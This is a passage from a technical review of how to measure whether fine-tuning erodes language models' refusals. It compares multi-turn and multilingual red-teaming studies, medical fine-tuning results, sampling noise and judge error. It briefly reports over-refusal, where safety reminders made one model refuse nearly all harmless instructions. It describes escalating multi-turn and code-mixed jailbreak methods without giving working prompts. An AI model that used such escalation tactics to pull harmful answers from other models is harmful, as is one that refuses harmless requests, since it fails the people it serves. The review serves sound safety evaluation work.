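The rise is large and appears in all six rows, but the study used only two opening requests. Each tree has 2,048 final replies but only two first replies, so with ten trees per row, the first-reply figures come from 20 replies. A model that answered 10% of the time would produce 20 safe replies about 12% of the time. The final replies are less informative than the same number of independent replies would be, because half of those in any tree descend from the same first reply.

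The simulated user in this study was a second copy of the model under test. This keeps the two sides evenly matched, but in a regression test, fine-tuning would change the simulated user along with the model being tested. The developer could avoid this by having the original model play the user both before and after fine-tuning.

### One conversation, three tests

In a live test, the tester responds to the model, so the original and fine-tuned versions face different conversations even when the tester is unchanged. Single-turn tests don't have this problem. Writing the conversation in advance solves it but creates other problems.

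A bookshop's chatbot, for example, might be instructed never to reveal the culprit in a detective novel. When a customer asks who did it, the original model declines and suggests rereading the letter in chapter three, while the fine-tuned model says it was someone in the family.

In a live test, the tester asks the original model about the letter and learns nothing more. The tester asks the fine-tuned model which member of the family, and gets a name. The fine-tuned model has failed, but it was asked an easier question, so the test can't show how the original would have answered that question.

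If the user messages are fixed in advance from a conversation with the original model, both versions receive "What does the letter prove?" as the second message. The fine-tuned model has never mentioned a letter, so it asks which one the user means, and the judge marks that reply as safe. The safety slip in the model's first reply counts only if the judge scores every turn.

With a fixed history, both versions receive a transcript in which the assistant has already declined and mentioned the letter, and each writes only the next reply. The question now makes sense, but the fine-tuned model starts from a refusal it wouldn't have given, and its own comments about the family never appear.

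The designs differ in what a developer can hold constant between the two runs:

| Source | User's messages come from | Same in both runs |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Han and colleagues | People, live, then saved | All user messages |
| *MultiBreak* | Language models, in advance | All user messages |
| *SafeDialBench* | People, live, then saved | All user messages and earlier replies |
| MM-ART | A second model, live | Opening message and tester |
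| Salmani and Lewis | A copy of the tested model, live | Opening message only |

Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations also fix only the user's messages.

### How badly fixed conversations fit

Some of the best evidence on this comes from ordinary question answering. In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) studied systems that answer a series of questions about a passage. They replaced the original answers in 100 scripted conversations with those of the best system. This made 23% of the questions invalid, most often because a word such as "it" no longer referred to anything.

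They also had people hold 1,446 live conversations with four systems. Tests with fixed histories reversed the live conversations' ranking of two systems. Tests with fixed questions and each system's own answers ranked all four in the same order as the live conversations, despite the invalid questions. This favors replaying the user's messages over supplying a whole history. But a refusal changes a conversation more than a wrong date does, so scripted harmful requests may fit the conversation worse than these questions did.

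Song and colleagues provide a rough check by replaying the human-written set on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every conversation in that set had produced a harmful reply when a person was writing it. On replay, about half did (48.8% according to one judge, 51.2% according to the other), although this model has none of the extra training given to the models the testers faced. Much of the drop could come from messages that no longer fit the replies, from the change of model, or from original successes that depended on luck.

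*MultiBreak* argues that its scripts flow naturally, based on two measures. The first found that neighboring messages were more similar in meaning than in a method that writes its messages live. But a scripted follow-up about a letter in a novel would score well on similarity to any reply about the novel, even one that never mentioned a letter. The second was GPT-4.1-mini's rating of how naturally whole conversations flowed. *MultiBreak* scored higher than the live method on one model (0.95 against 0.88) and lower on the other (0.71 against 0.76). Conversations built from stock templates scored highest on both, so the rating probably doesn't detect follow-ups that don't fit the previous reply very well.

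A study from OpenAI gives more favorable evidence for fixed histories. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write only the next reply. To isolate the effect of using another model's history, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2 with its replies to its own conversations. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior, the rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

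An error this large is modest for misbehavior that occurs in a few of every 100,000 replies, but for a compliance rate it is the gap between 10% and 25%. Most of these users also weren't pressing for a harmful answer, and a model's earlier replies probably matter more when a user is.

### Separating the model from the conversation

A developer can combine live and fixed conversations to see how much of a change comes from each source. Write C(m | u) for the compliance rate of model m when the user's messages come from live conversations with model u. The change that a live test measures then splits into two parts:

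C(new | new) − C(old | old) = [C(new | old) − C(old | old)] + [C(new | new) − C(new | old)]

The first bracket compares the models on the same user messages. The second measures the change in compliance when the tester can adapt to the fine-tuned model. In a hypothetical example, compliance in live conversations rises from 20% to 45% after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model complies in 32% of conversations when it receives the messages written for the original. Of the 25-point increase, 12 points appear with identical messages and the other 13 appear only when the tester adapts.

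Those 13 points aren't an error to subtract, because real users adapt too. They may still be partly an artifact, since a script written for the original model fits the fine-tuned model less well and can lower its compliance. To keep the first bracket fair, the developer should also resend the saved messages to the original, because if its replies vary at random, the messages may no longer fit it perfectly either.

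Some tests use both scripted and live follow-ups. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) starts with the same 466 medical questions in each setting, then uses frozen follow-ups in one and live follow-ups in another. *PresenceBench* (2026) scores models only on scripted messages and uses live conversations for diagnosis.

If a test has to be live, the developer can still reduce the differences between conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses the same simulated user, instructions and settings for every model, and gives each conversation a list of objectives to cover. By contrast, MM-ART's tester only has to stay within a category of harm, so two of its conversations can start with the same message and end up asking for different things. Simulated users are also imperfect substitutes for real people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared the two and found that simulated users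 often wrote messages that were too long and too polite.

### Language and conversation length together

MM-ART is especially relevant here because it varies language and conversation length in the same experiment. Singhania and colleagues tested four Llama models, Mistral Large 2 and Command R+ in seven languages. Their headline figures leave out the two smallest Llama models:

| Average of four models | By turn 1 (%) | By turn 5 (%) |
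|---|---|---|
| English | 21 | 36 |
| Japanese | 34 | 62 |

In English, compliance rises 15 points between the first turn and the fifth, from 21% to 36%. First-turn compliance in Japanese is 34%, which is 13 points higher than in English. If the two effects added up, compliance in Japanese by turn five would be 21 + 15 + 13 = 49%. If they multiplied, it would be 21 × (36 ÷ 21) × (34 ÷ 21), or about 58%. The measured rate is 62%, higher than either estimate. A developer who had tested English conversations and single Japanese requests, and added the two gaps, would have underestimated turn-five compliance in Japanese by 13 points.

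The averages for all six models support part of this. The last two columns show predictions for each language based on the rise in English from 23.6% to 40.9%.

| Language | By turn 1 (%) | By turn 5 (%) | Predicted by adding (%) | Predicted by multiplying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.6 | 40.9 | – | – |
| Spanish | 22.8 | 44.7 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| French | 24.3 | 48.5 | 41.6 | 42.1 |
| German | 27.7 | 53.0 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
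| Arabic | 34.3 | 59.0 | 51.6 | 59.4 |
| Hindi | 38.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 66.4 |
| Japanese | 42.2 | 71.1 | 59.5 | 73.1 |

Adding the effects underestimates the combined effect in all six languages. Multiplying them slightly overestimates it in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, so the headline result that the combined effect in Japanese is larger than the multiplied one depends on which models are averaged. Multiplication also can't be a general rule, because it predicts a compliance rate of 111% for Llama-3.2-1B in Japanese.

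On the first turn, the models were slightly safer in Spanish than in English, but by the fifth turn they were 3.8 points worse in Spanish. A developer who tests in the right language can therefore still miss a gap by stopping after one turn.

These percentages count a conversation as a failure if any reply up to that turn was unsafe. The score therefore can't fall as the conversation gets longer, even if later replies are safe, and 36% by turn five doesn't mean that 36% of fifth replies were unsafe. Part of the rise would appear just from giving the user more tries. Jamil and Schmitt's rates for each separate turn, by contrast, fell between the second and third turns. *CompanionSafe* (2026) avoids a running total by generating 1,300 new conversations at each of four lengths, so its rate for seven turns can be lower than its rate for five.

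A running total makes it possible to calculate how many of the conversations that were safe after the first turn failed later. In English, 79% of conversations were safe after the first turn, and 15% of all conversations failed later, which is 19% of those that had been safe. In Japanese, 66% were safe after the first turn, and 28% of all conversations failed later, which is 42% of those that had been safe. Conversations that would have passed a single-turn test were therefore more than twice as likely to fail later in Japanese as in English.

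Some of that difference could come from the machine translation of every later message and reply, and Meta doesn't officially support Japanese in these Llama models. The rates also depend heavily on the judge. A second judge gave rates four to five times lower, though the pattern across languages was similar.

### After an opening refusal

In MM-ART, only 6.6% of conversations that opened with a refusal later failed, and the rate was low in every language, including English (3.8%) and Japanese (5.7%). This seems to contradict the 61.4% that Jamil and Schmitt report for conversations with a safe first reply.

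Much of the difference comes from the definitions. Singhania and colleagues define a refusal as a reply that declines the request and gives no information. Jamil and Schmitt also count warnings and referrals to a doctor as safe replies, and these keep the conversation going.

On average across all models and languages in MM-ART, 30.5% of first replies were unsafe, 29.0% were refusals, and the remaining 40.5% or so were safe but engaged with the request. By turn five, 54.7% of all conversations had failed, 24.2 points more than after the first turn. Only 6.6% of the conversations that opened with a refusal later failed, which accounts for about 1.9 of those points. The other 22.3 points must come from conversations that opened with a safe but engaged reply, so about 55% of those later failed, which is close to Jamil and Schmitt's 61.4%.

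Jamil and Schmitt's user pursues the same medication plan in every message, while MM-ART's tester can move to another subject within the category in its follow-ups. Singhania and colleagues attribute the 6.6% to the refusal staying in the conversation and influencing later replies, though the requests may also explain some of it.

In a regression test, the type of safe reply matters as well as how many replies are safe. Suppose that fine-tuning turned the opening refusals in 10% of conversations into polite, harmless engagement. Single-turn compliance wouldn't change, but if those conversations failed at the 55% rate instead of 6.6%, compliance by turn five would rise by about 5 points. A developer who labels first replies as refusals, safe answers or unsafe answers would see the shift on the first turn, but would need longer conversations to find out whether it led to harm.

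## Medical fine-tuning tested in Japanese and English conversations

Two models became less safe in Japanese medical conversations after medical fine-tuning, according to JMedEthicBench, a benchmark published in January 2026. It combines fine-tuning, several turns and a language other than English, while the experiments described so far studied only one or two of these at a time. But the results don't show whether a single-turn English test would have missed this decline in safety. In a separate study that used only single English requests, another medical model had lost so many refusals that any developer running the test would have noticed.

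### From ethics guidelines to test conversations

To build the benchmark, the researchers took 67 medical-ethics guidelines from the Japan Medical Association and produced harmful requests that would break them. In the published example, a hospital wants to withhold treatment from uninsured foreign patients until they pay. They kept a request only if models from at least two of five families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) refused it. This removes requests that hardly any model treats as harmful, but it also removes subtly harmful ones that most models fail to detect.

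Four language models then turned the requests into more than 50,000 conversations with three user messages each. The test set contains 2,345 of these conversations. The user's messages are fixed in advance, so they may not fit the model's replies. In the published example, the second message thanks the model for its helpful answer, which would make no sense after a refusal.

The researchers tested 22 models, six of them medical; another version of the paper covers 27. Two language models scored the replies from 1 to 10, with a human check on the scoring. A reply earns 9 or 10 if it recognizes the ethical problem, anticipates the harm and suggests a sound alternative. It earns 1 or 2 if it misses an obvious violation or promotes dangerous behavior. The scores don't measure how often a model complies, because a model can lose points for explaining itself badly as well as for giving harmful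 help, and a curt refusal may not earn full marks.

The researchers found little sign that the test favors Qwen models, which helped to filter the requests and write the conversations. Qwen models averaged 6.27, while three models from families not used to build the benchmark averaged 6.17. Qwen models also scored no better on conversations that a Qwen model had written. A bias would matter here because the best evidence on fine-tuning comes from two Qwen models.

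### Two models before and after medical training

The six medical models averaged 5.09, compared with 8.81 for the Claude models and 8.75 for the GPT models. That difference says little about fine-tuning, since the medical models didn't start out as Claude or GPT. Most of them have no matching original among the 22. MedGemma, for example, comes from Google's Gemma 3, which the researchers didn't test. For two medical models, though, they also tested the original:

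| Original model | Original score | Score of medical version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

Both changes are large for this test. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised the original model's score by 0.80, and medical training lowered the larger model's score by almost twice that. The medical version of Qwen3-32B scored lower than the original Qwen3-8B. With 2,345 conversations per model, the choice of conversations is unlikely to explain a difference of a full point.

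Intelligent Internet built the smaller medical model, *II-Medical-8B*, by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B for eight passes on 555,000 examples, nearly all of them medical questions with worked reasoning, and then using reinforcement learning on difficult reasoning problems, according to the model's card. The card lists no refusals or other safety data. The company filtered its largest source to keep only medicine and biology, which would have removed most of any general safety examples it contained.

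The card names one dataset as Chinese and none as Japanese. The Japanese score therefore seems to have fallen after training in other languages, a case that Hawkins and colleagues left out of their main experiments. However, this is only one developer's recipe, and the card doesn't show which of the two training stages lowered the score. The company also tested a version saved after the first stage, so running JMedEthicBench on that version would help to separate the effects of the two stages.

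Intelligent Internet reports that the finished model scored 40% on HealthBench, comparable to OpenAI's o1. The model card describes HealthBench as a test of performance and safety in healthcare, but gives no refusal results from before and after training. A good HealthBench score didn't guarantee a good score in these conversations.

Part of the fall could come from how the researchers ran the medical model. In the company's tests, it correctly answered 87.8% of the questions in MedQA, a set of English-language medical exam questions. In the 27-model version of the JMedEthicBench paper, it correctly answered only 32.8% of the English licensing-exam questions. The exams differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so a length limit or an unexpected answer format could have lowered its score. If something similar happened in the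 safety test, some replies may have scored badly because they were incomplete.

The original Qwen3 models can also answer with or without written reasoning. Conley and Chang's results for Grok show that this setting can matter a lot in conversations, so a fair comparison would have to hold it constant.

### Would the first turn have shown the loss?

The overall scores aren't enough to answer this, because very different patterns across the three turns can produce the same average. The turn scores below are invented, but their averages match those of Qwen3-8B and its medical version, assuming each turn counts equally.

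| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Medical version, loss in later turns | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Medical version, loss mostly in turn 1 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

A developer who scored only the first reply would see no change in one case and a drop of 2.5 points in the other, more than twice the drop in the average.

The paper's turn-by-turn comparison doesn't answer the question either, because its median first-turn score of 9.5 combines all the models. The six medical models supply only 27% of the replies, so their first replies could all have scored badly and the median could still be 9.5 if the other models scored well enough. Separate scores at each turn for each original model and its medical version would answer the question.

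Even first-turn scores wouldn't show how the model would have done on a normal single-turn test, because such a test sends the harmful request itself, while these conversations open with something milder. In the published example, the first message is a harmless question about the history of hospital finances, and the model's answer scores 10. A high first-turn score can therefore mean that the model answered a harmless question rather than refused a harmful one.

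A better comparison would use the original harmful requests from which the conversations were made, which the researchers already have because they used them for filtering. If Qwen3-8B and its medical version refused these requests equally often, but the medical version did worse in the conversations, a single-turn test would have missed the loss. If the medical version already refused fewer of the original requests, a single-turn test would have been enough to show a problem.

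### The fall from 9.5 to 5.5

Across all 22 models, the median score fell from 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the last. The 27-model version of the paper reports a drop from 9.5 to 5.0 and concludes that safety boundaries erode over a conversation. These drops are weak evidence that longer conversations themselves weaken refusals, because the later messages were designed to make more harmful requests. In the published example, the scores were 10, 6 and 1 as the model went from answering a history question to writing instructions for turning patients away.

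A model could show the same fall in score even if earlier turns had no effect on its answers. Suppose a model answers every harmless question well, scoring 10. It refuses half of the openly harmful requests, whatever came before, and scores 10 when it refuses and 1 when it complies. Its score would be 10 on the first turn, and both its average and median would be 5.5 on the last, even though its refusals had not weakened during the conversation.

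The difference between turns was statistically significant (p < 0.001), with a large effect size. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the lower scores, but the earlier messages, the harsher request, or both could have caused them. The control that sends the final request alone would separate these effects if the request still made sense without the earlier messages.

The conversations are still useful for a regression test. Qwen3-8B and its medical version faced the same escalation, so the escalation can't explain why one scored lower than the other. It only makes a drop in one model's scores over the course of a conversation hard to interpret.

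### Worse in English than in Japanese

The researchers also ran the six medical models on an English version of the test. All six passed fewer conversations in English than in Japanese. One passed 16.9% in Japanese and 8.0% in English. Singhania and colleagues found the opposite for general models, which complied with harmful requests more often in Japanese.

The 27-model version gives a full breakdown and each model's accuracy on medical licensing exams. It differs slightly in that MedGemma-4B did equally well in both languages.

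| Medical model | Passed, Japanese (%) | Passed, English (%) | Exam, Japanese (%) | Exam, English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 21.6 | 11.9 | 80.3 | 87.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 16.8 | 7.9 | 45.6 | 44.6 |
| II-Medical-32B | 8.3 | 6.2 | 66.6 | 76.0 |
| II-Medical-8B | 7.7 | 4.9 | 39.0 | 32.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 13.7 | 9.7 | 56.8 | 57.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 13.2 | 13.2 | 37.6 | 35.9 |

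That version counts a conversation as a pass if any turn scores above 2, but the researchers can't have calculated the pass rates that way. If they had, every reply in the other 92.3% of II-Medical-8B's Japanese conversations would have scored 2 or less, and the model's average could be no higher than about 2.6. It received 4.50. The pass rates come from a single judge, GPT-4o-mini, but a different judge probably wouldn't explain such a large gap. More likely, a conversation passed only if every turn scored above 2, so the pass rate would depend mainly on how a model handles the most harmful message.

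One possible reason for the lower English scores is that the models give more capable, and so more harmful, answers in English. This fits HuatuoGPT-o1-72B and II-Medical-32B, which did better on the English exam. But HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and II-Medical-8B did slightly better on the Japanese exam and still passed fewer English conversations. Translation might also have made some requests blunter or changed how serious they sounded.

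Each of these medical models had a pass rate in English as low as its rate in Japanese or lower, which suggests that English tests don't always overstate a model's safety. A developer who tested any of these models only in English would still have had good reason not to release it. The low rates in both languages also support the researchers' view that the problem isn't specific to Japanese.

But the results don't show how much fine-tuning reduced safety in English, because the researchers didn't run the original models on the English conversations. An English regression test could have overestimated the damage in Japanese or missed almost all of it, depending on how many English conversations the original Qwen3-8B would have passed.

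Testing Qwen3-8B and II-Medical-8B on the plain requests and on the conversations, in both languages, takes eight runs. The researchers have already done three, and the other five would take fairly little compute. With all eight, they could calculate the loss separately for each language and each format.

### What single English requests reveal

Medical models can also fail badly on single requests in English. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested models on MedHarm, a set of 1,100 medical requests in ten categories, including poisoning, overdose and harm to pregnant women. A language model judged whether each reply contained any unsafe medical content, even if partial or hedged. Its judgments matched human labels on 91% of the 200 replies that people also labelled.

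The table shows the share of unsafe replies for six fine-tuned models and the models they came from. Llama-3-8B's starting rate is calculated from the reported rise.

| Fine-tuned model | Starting model | Unsafe, before → after (%) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6 → 61.2 | +59.6 |
| Medical-Finetuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6 → 4.8 | +3.2 |
| FuseChat (general data) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6 → 4.5 | +2.9 |
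| FuseChat (general data) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7 → 26.9 | +6.2 |
| JSL-Med | Llama-3-8B | 52.6 → 62.7 | +10.1 |
| Aloe | Llama-3.1-8B, without chat training | 59.7 → 23.9 | −35.8 |

Any developer who ran this test on UltraMedical would have noticed the loss of refusals. The share of replies with concrete, usable instructions for causing harm rose from 1.5% to 47.5%, so the change went beyond vague or borderline advice. Better medical knowledge can't be the main cause, because the original Llama model had refused nearly all of these requests.

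The damage varied by subject. In the category on illegal organ removal, unsafe replies rose from 11.8% to 92.7%. That category accounted for about 13 of the original model's 18 or so unsafe replies, so a short test without it would have made the original model look almost perfectly safe.

The other medical version of the same Llama model got only 3.2 points worse, about the same as the FuseChat model trained on general data. Medical training therefore doesn't have to destroy refusals, and a developer can't predict how much they will weaken from the subject of the data. The change may look small partly because Li and colleagues capped replies from some fine-tuned models at 128 tokens instead of 512, which leaves less room for unsafe detail.

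### Does safety data prevent the loss?

Aloe is the only model in the table that became safer. Li and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which included safety examples as well as medical knowledge. This is plausible, since adding refusals to the training data kept compliance low in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, and the II-Medical models, the smaller of which had no listed safety data, became less safe.

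Aloe's 35.8-point improvement isn't comparable with UltraMedical's 59.6-point decline because they started from different models. UltraMedical started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained to refuse, while Aloe started from the version without that training, which gave unsafe replies to 59.7% of the requests. Aloe's developers were therefore adding refusals rather than preserving existing ones. Aloe is still 22.3 points worse than Meta's own chat model, which gave unsafe replies to only 1.6% of the requests.

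Aloe's result doesn't show whether safety data prevents erosion, because it doesn't compare the same model trained on the same medical data with and without the safety examples. It does show that a medical model can refuse more often after fine-tuning and still refuse much less often than an ordinary chat model.

### When the same models control a robot

Another single-turn test gave the opposite result for UltraMedical. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received 270 separate harmful instructions, such as to ignore an alarm or display a patient's records on a television. It could refuse or reply with an action for the robot. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

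Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general ones. Seven of them had fewer violations than their general counterparts. Across all fourteen, the violation rate fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.451). The changes differed consistently between developers. Violations were lower in the UltraMedical models and higher in the Aloe, Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM models. MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters but safer at 27 billion.

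The two studies may not actually disagree about Aloe. Nakao and Takemoto compared it with a general-purpose counterpart, which was probably the chat model. If so, Aloe was less safe than the chat model in both studies. The results for UltraMedical do point in opposite directions, but the starting rates may explain much of the difference. On MedHarm, the original Llama model gave so few unsafe replies that its rate had little room to fall. In the robot test, every Llama model had a violation rate above 60%, with an average of 80.7%, so fine-tuning had much less room to raise the rate.

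The command format may also affect the results. The robot accepts only a fixed set of commands, and a model fine-tuned on medical questions might produce fewer valid ones, which would lower its violation rate without making it more cautious. Nakao and Takemoto tested every model on 270 harmless instructions as well, but they counted only explicit refusals as over-refusal, so that figure doesn't include failed attempts to help.

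The same model can also have very different rates in the two tests. The Qwen version of Aloe gave unsafe replies to 22.6% of the MedHarm requests, but its violation rate in the robot test was above 80%. A robot developer who relied on MedHarm would badly underestimate the risk, and the robot test would be of little use to someone building a medical chatbot.

Small changes in the instructions can affect refusals as much as fine-tuning does. When Nakao and Takemoto added short reminders to behave responsibly, MedGemma-4B's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. A regression test therefore has to use the same reminders in both runs.

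## Telling a lost refusal from noise and judge error

The compliance rate can rise after fine-tuning even if the model hasn't lost any refusals. A model's output is partly random, two training runs on the same data produce different models, and judges mislabel some replies. Any of these can move the rate by several points, which is as large as some of the losses a developer would want to catch.

### The same data, five training runs

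In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each of five passes through the data. With some further runs, they had 150 checkpoints to test on the 440 English SORRY-Bench requests.

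Compliance rose substantially in every combination, but the size of the rise depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, after four passes over Dolly, Llama answered 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Someone comparing two datasets with one run of each could easily mistake this for an effect of the data.

The seed matters less to a developer who is releasing one checkpoint, because only that checkpoint's behavior counts. But a developer who wants to know whether a dataset is safe to train on needs several runs with different seeds. A developer who retrains a model after it passes has to test it again.

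Testing a single checkpoint five times at a temperature of 0.7 also gave different scores, and the scores usually varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Given one request for racist abuse, the same Llama checkpoint scolded the user on one try and complied on another. Averaged over the seeds, Llama complied more often at 0.7 than at 0, while temperature had no clear effect on how often Mistral complied.

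As a control, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. Compliance was much lower than after training on the original answers, so most of the lost refusals seem to come from the content of the data and not from training itself.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often chance changes the outcome for individual requests. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with no further fine-tuning, answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. On average, 24.9% of the requests received more than one label. Even at a temperature of 0, where a model should always give the same reply, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. Rounding errors in the hardware can change a reply, and the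 judge isn't perfectly consistent.

The unstable requests were concentrated in certain subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Leaving out copyright requests, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did, should therefore make a test less noisy.

Larsen recommends sampling several replies per request at higher temperatures, because a single reply at temperature 1.0 matched Llama's usual label only 90.3% of the time. That is good advice when each request needs the right label. In an average compliance rate, many of these errors cancel out, and new requests add more information than repeats, so one reply to each of 440 requests gives a more precise average than five replies to each of 88. Repeated sampling is still needed to estimate whether a persistent user would eventually get an answer.

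Very small prompt sets are close to useless for telling a lost refusal from noise. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports training and testing the same setup twice with ten prompts. The refusal rate was 20% in one run and 40% in the other, a difference of two replies. With ten prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76%.

### A different benchmark, the opposite result

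The choice of test requests can change whether fine-tuning appears to have made a model more or less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful English requests from four sets. After training on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies much less often than before to requests from SORRY-Bench, but more often to those from BeaverTails-Intent.

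The reason may be that the sets contain different kinds of requests. BeaverTails-Intent has 500 requests that GPT-4o classified as clearly harmful, while SORRY-Bench also covers areas such as unqualified medical and legal advice. Chance may also have contributed, since the original model gave harmful replies to only 5.1% of all the requests, and a few replies can visibly change a rate that low. Either way, a developer should choose the set before seeing any results and report each type of harm separately.

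The choice of judge can also reverse a trend. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, its rate of harmful replies fell between the first and fifth passes according to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, but compliance rose overall according to the SORRY-Bench judge. Llama Guard looks for harmful content, while the SORRY-Bench judge checks whether the reply helps with the request. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, the SORRY-Bench judge found that two fine-tuned models had complied with a request for insults. A separate tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1 gave one reply 0.90 and the other 0.04, because the second was a harmless remark about the economy.

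### Replies that neither refuse nor answer

Fine-tuning can also leave a model unable to write a proper reply. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions whose answers are single letters. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. The measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% in Qwen3-8B. The researchers conclude that Llama Guard misclassified the models' inability to reply properly as unsafe behaviour.

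SORRY-Bench's definition would count the same letters as refusals, so the broken models would look safer than before. This may have happened to the smallest Qwen model in Hawkins and colleagues' experiments.

Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a case in which confused replies could be counted as safe. A volunteer team wrote harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian in one sentence, as many bilingual people do, and sent them to the multilingual model Tiny Aya. The original model refused 66% of the prompts. It gave confused replies to about another 30%, such as answering in the wrong language, translating the prompt or writing nonsense. A judge with only two labels would have called 96% of the replies safe.

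The team then fine-tuned the model on harmful data in English, and the share of confused replies rose to about 44–45%. Cohere Labs doesn't give the matching refusal rates, but a judge with only two labels could miss a drop in refusals. If compliance had stayed at 4%, refusals would have fallen from 66% to about 51%, and the judge would still have scored the model 96% safe. Fine-tuning on harmless data might cause less confusion, and the team's work is preliminary.

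The confused replies also make it unclear how safe the original model was. If Tiny Aya learned to understand the prompts that had confused it, it might refuse them all, leaving compliance at 4%, or answer them all, raising compliance to 34%.

To catch such cases, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of a model's replies, which is high when the text is incoherent. They calculated it with GPT-2, an English model whose scores would be unreliable for Hindi, so asking the model ordinary harmless questions is a better check in other languages.

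### One set of conversations, two judges

Even for coherent replies, the measured failure rate depends on the judge. When Singhania and colleagues switched from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Llama Guard 3 on the same conversations, the average failure rate fell four- to fivefold, to 11.2%. They read a selection of the conversations and found that Llama Guard missed many unsafe replies in which the harm was less obvious, though the replies it did label unsafe were reliably so.

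The effect on a regression test depends on two properties of the judge. Let s be the share of harmful replies that it catches, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. If C is the true compliance rate, then:

C measured = s × C + f × (1 − C)

If s and f are the same before and after fine-tuning, the measured erosion is:

D measured = (s − f) × D

Suppose a judge flags 22% of harmful replies and no harmless ones. If true compliance rises from 20% to 40%, the measured rate rises from 4.4% to 8.8%. A developer who tolerates increases of up to 10 points would accept the model, although the true increase is 20 points.

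If fine-tuning changes the style of the replies, s and f may change too, and the judge's results can then show erosion that didn't happen. Suppose true compliance stays at 30%, but the judge catches 60% of the original model's hedged answers and 80% of the fine-tuned model's blunter ones. Measured compliance then rises from 18% to 24%. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns of a similar error in programs that search replies for refusal phrases. These programs tend to exaggerate the damage because they undercount refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that varies with each model's style.

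Judges may also behave differently across languages. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated 356 English requests and replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. They checked whether six judges gave each reply the same label in every language, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For requests about violence and similar harms, alpha was between 0.86 and 0.99 on whether the reply was a refusal, but between 0.37 and 0.80 on whether it was safe. A regression test across languages is therefore more reliable when the judge looks for refusals than when it judges safety in general.

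Percent agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is. On requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, the judge Command-A gave matching refusal labels 99.9% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.00. The replies contained almost no refusals, so the judge could get matching labels by nearly always answering "no". The study also used translations of fluent English replies, which are easier to judge than the garbled Telugu that a small model might write.

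Agreement with people is a better test of a judge, but published figures often combine several languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in 12 South Asian languages, GPT-4o's labels agreed moderately well with bilingual reviewers' labels (Cohen's kappa of about 0.64). That average could hide much worse agreement in one language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists several studies with the same limitation, and others that never compared the judge with people.

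### Counting the requests that changed

Suppose that compliance rises from 10% to 15% on a set of 440 requests. If the two runs had used separate sets of that size, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 440 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 440) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

The rise is then about 2.2 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 80 tests. With 100 requests, the standard error is 4.7 points and the rise is 1.1 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in seven tests.

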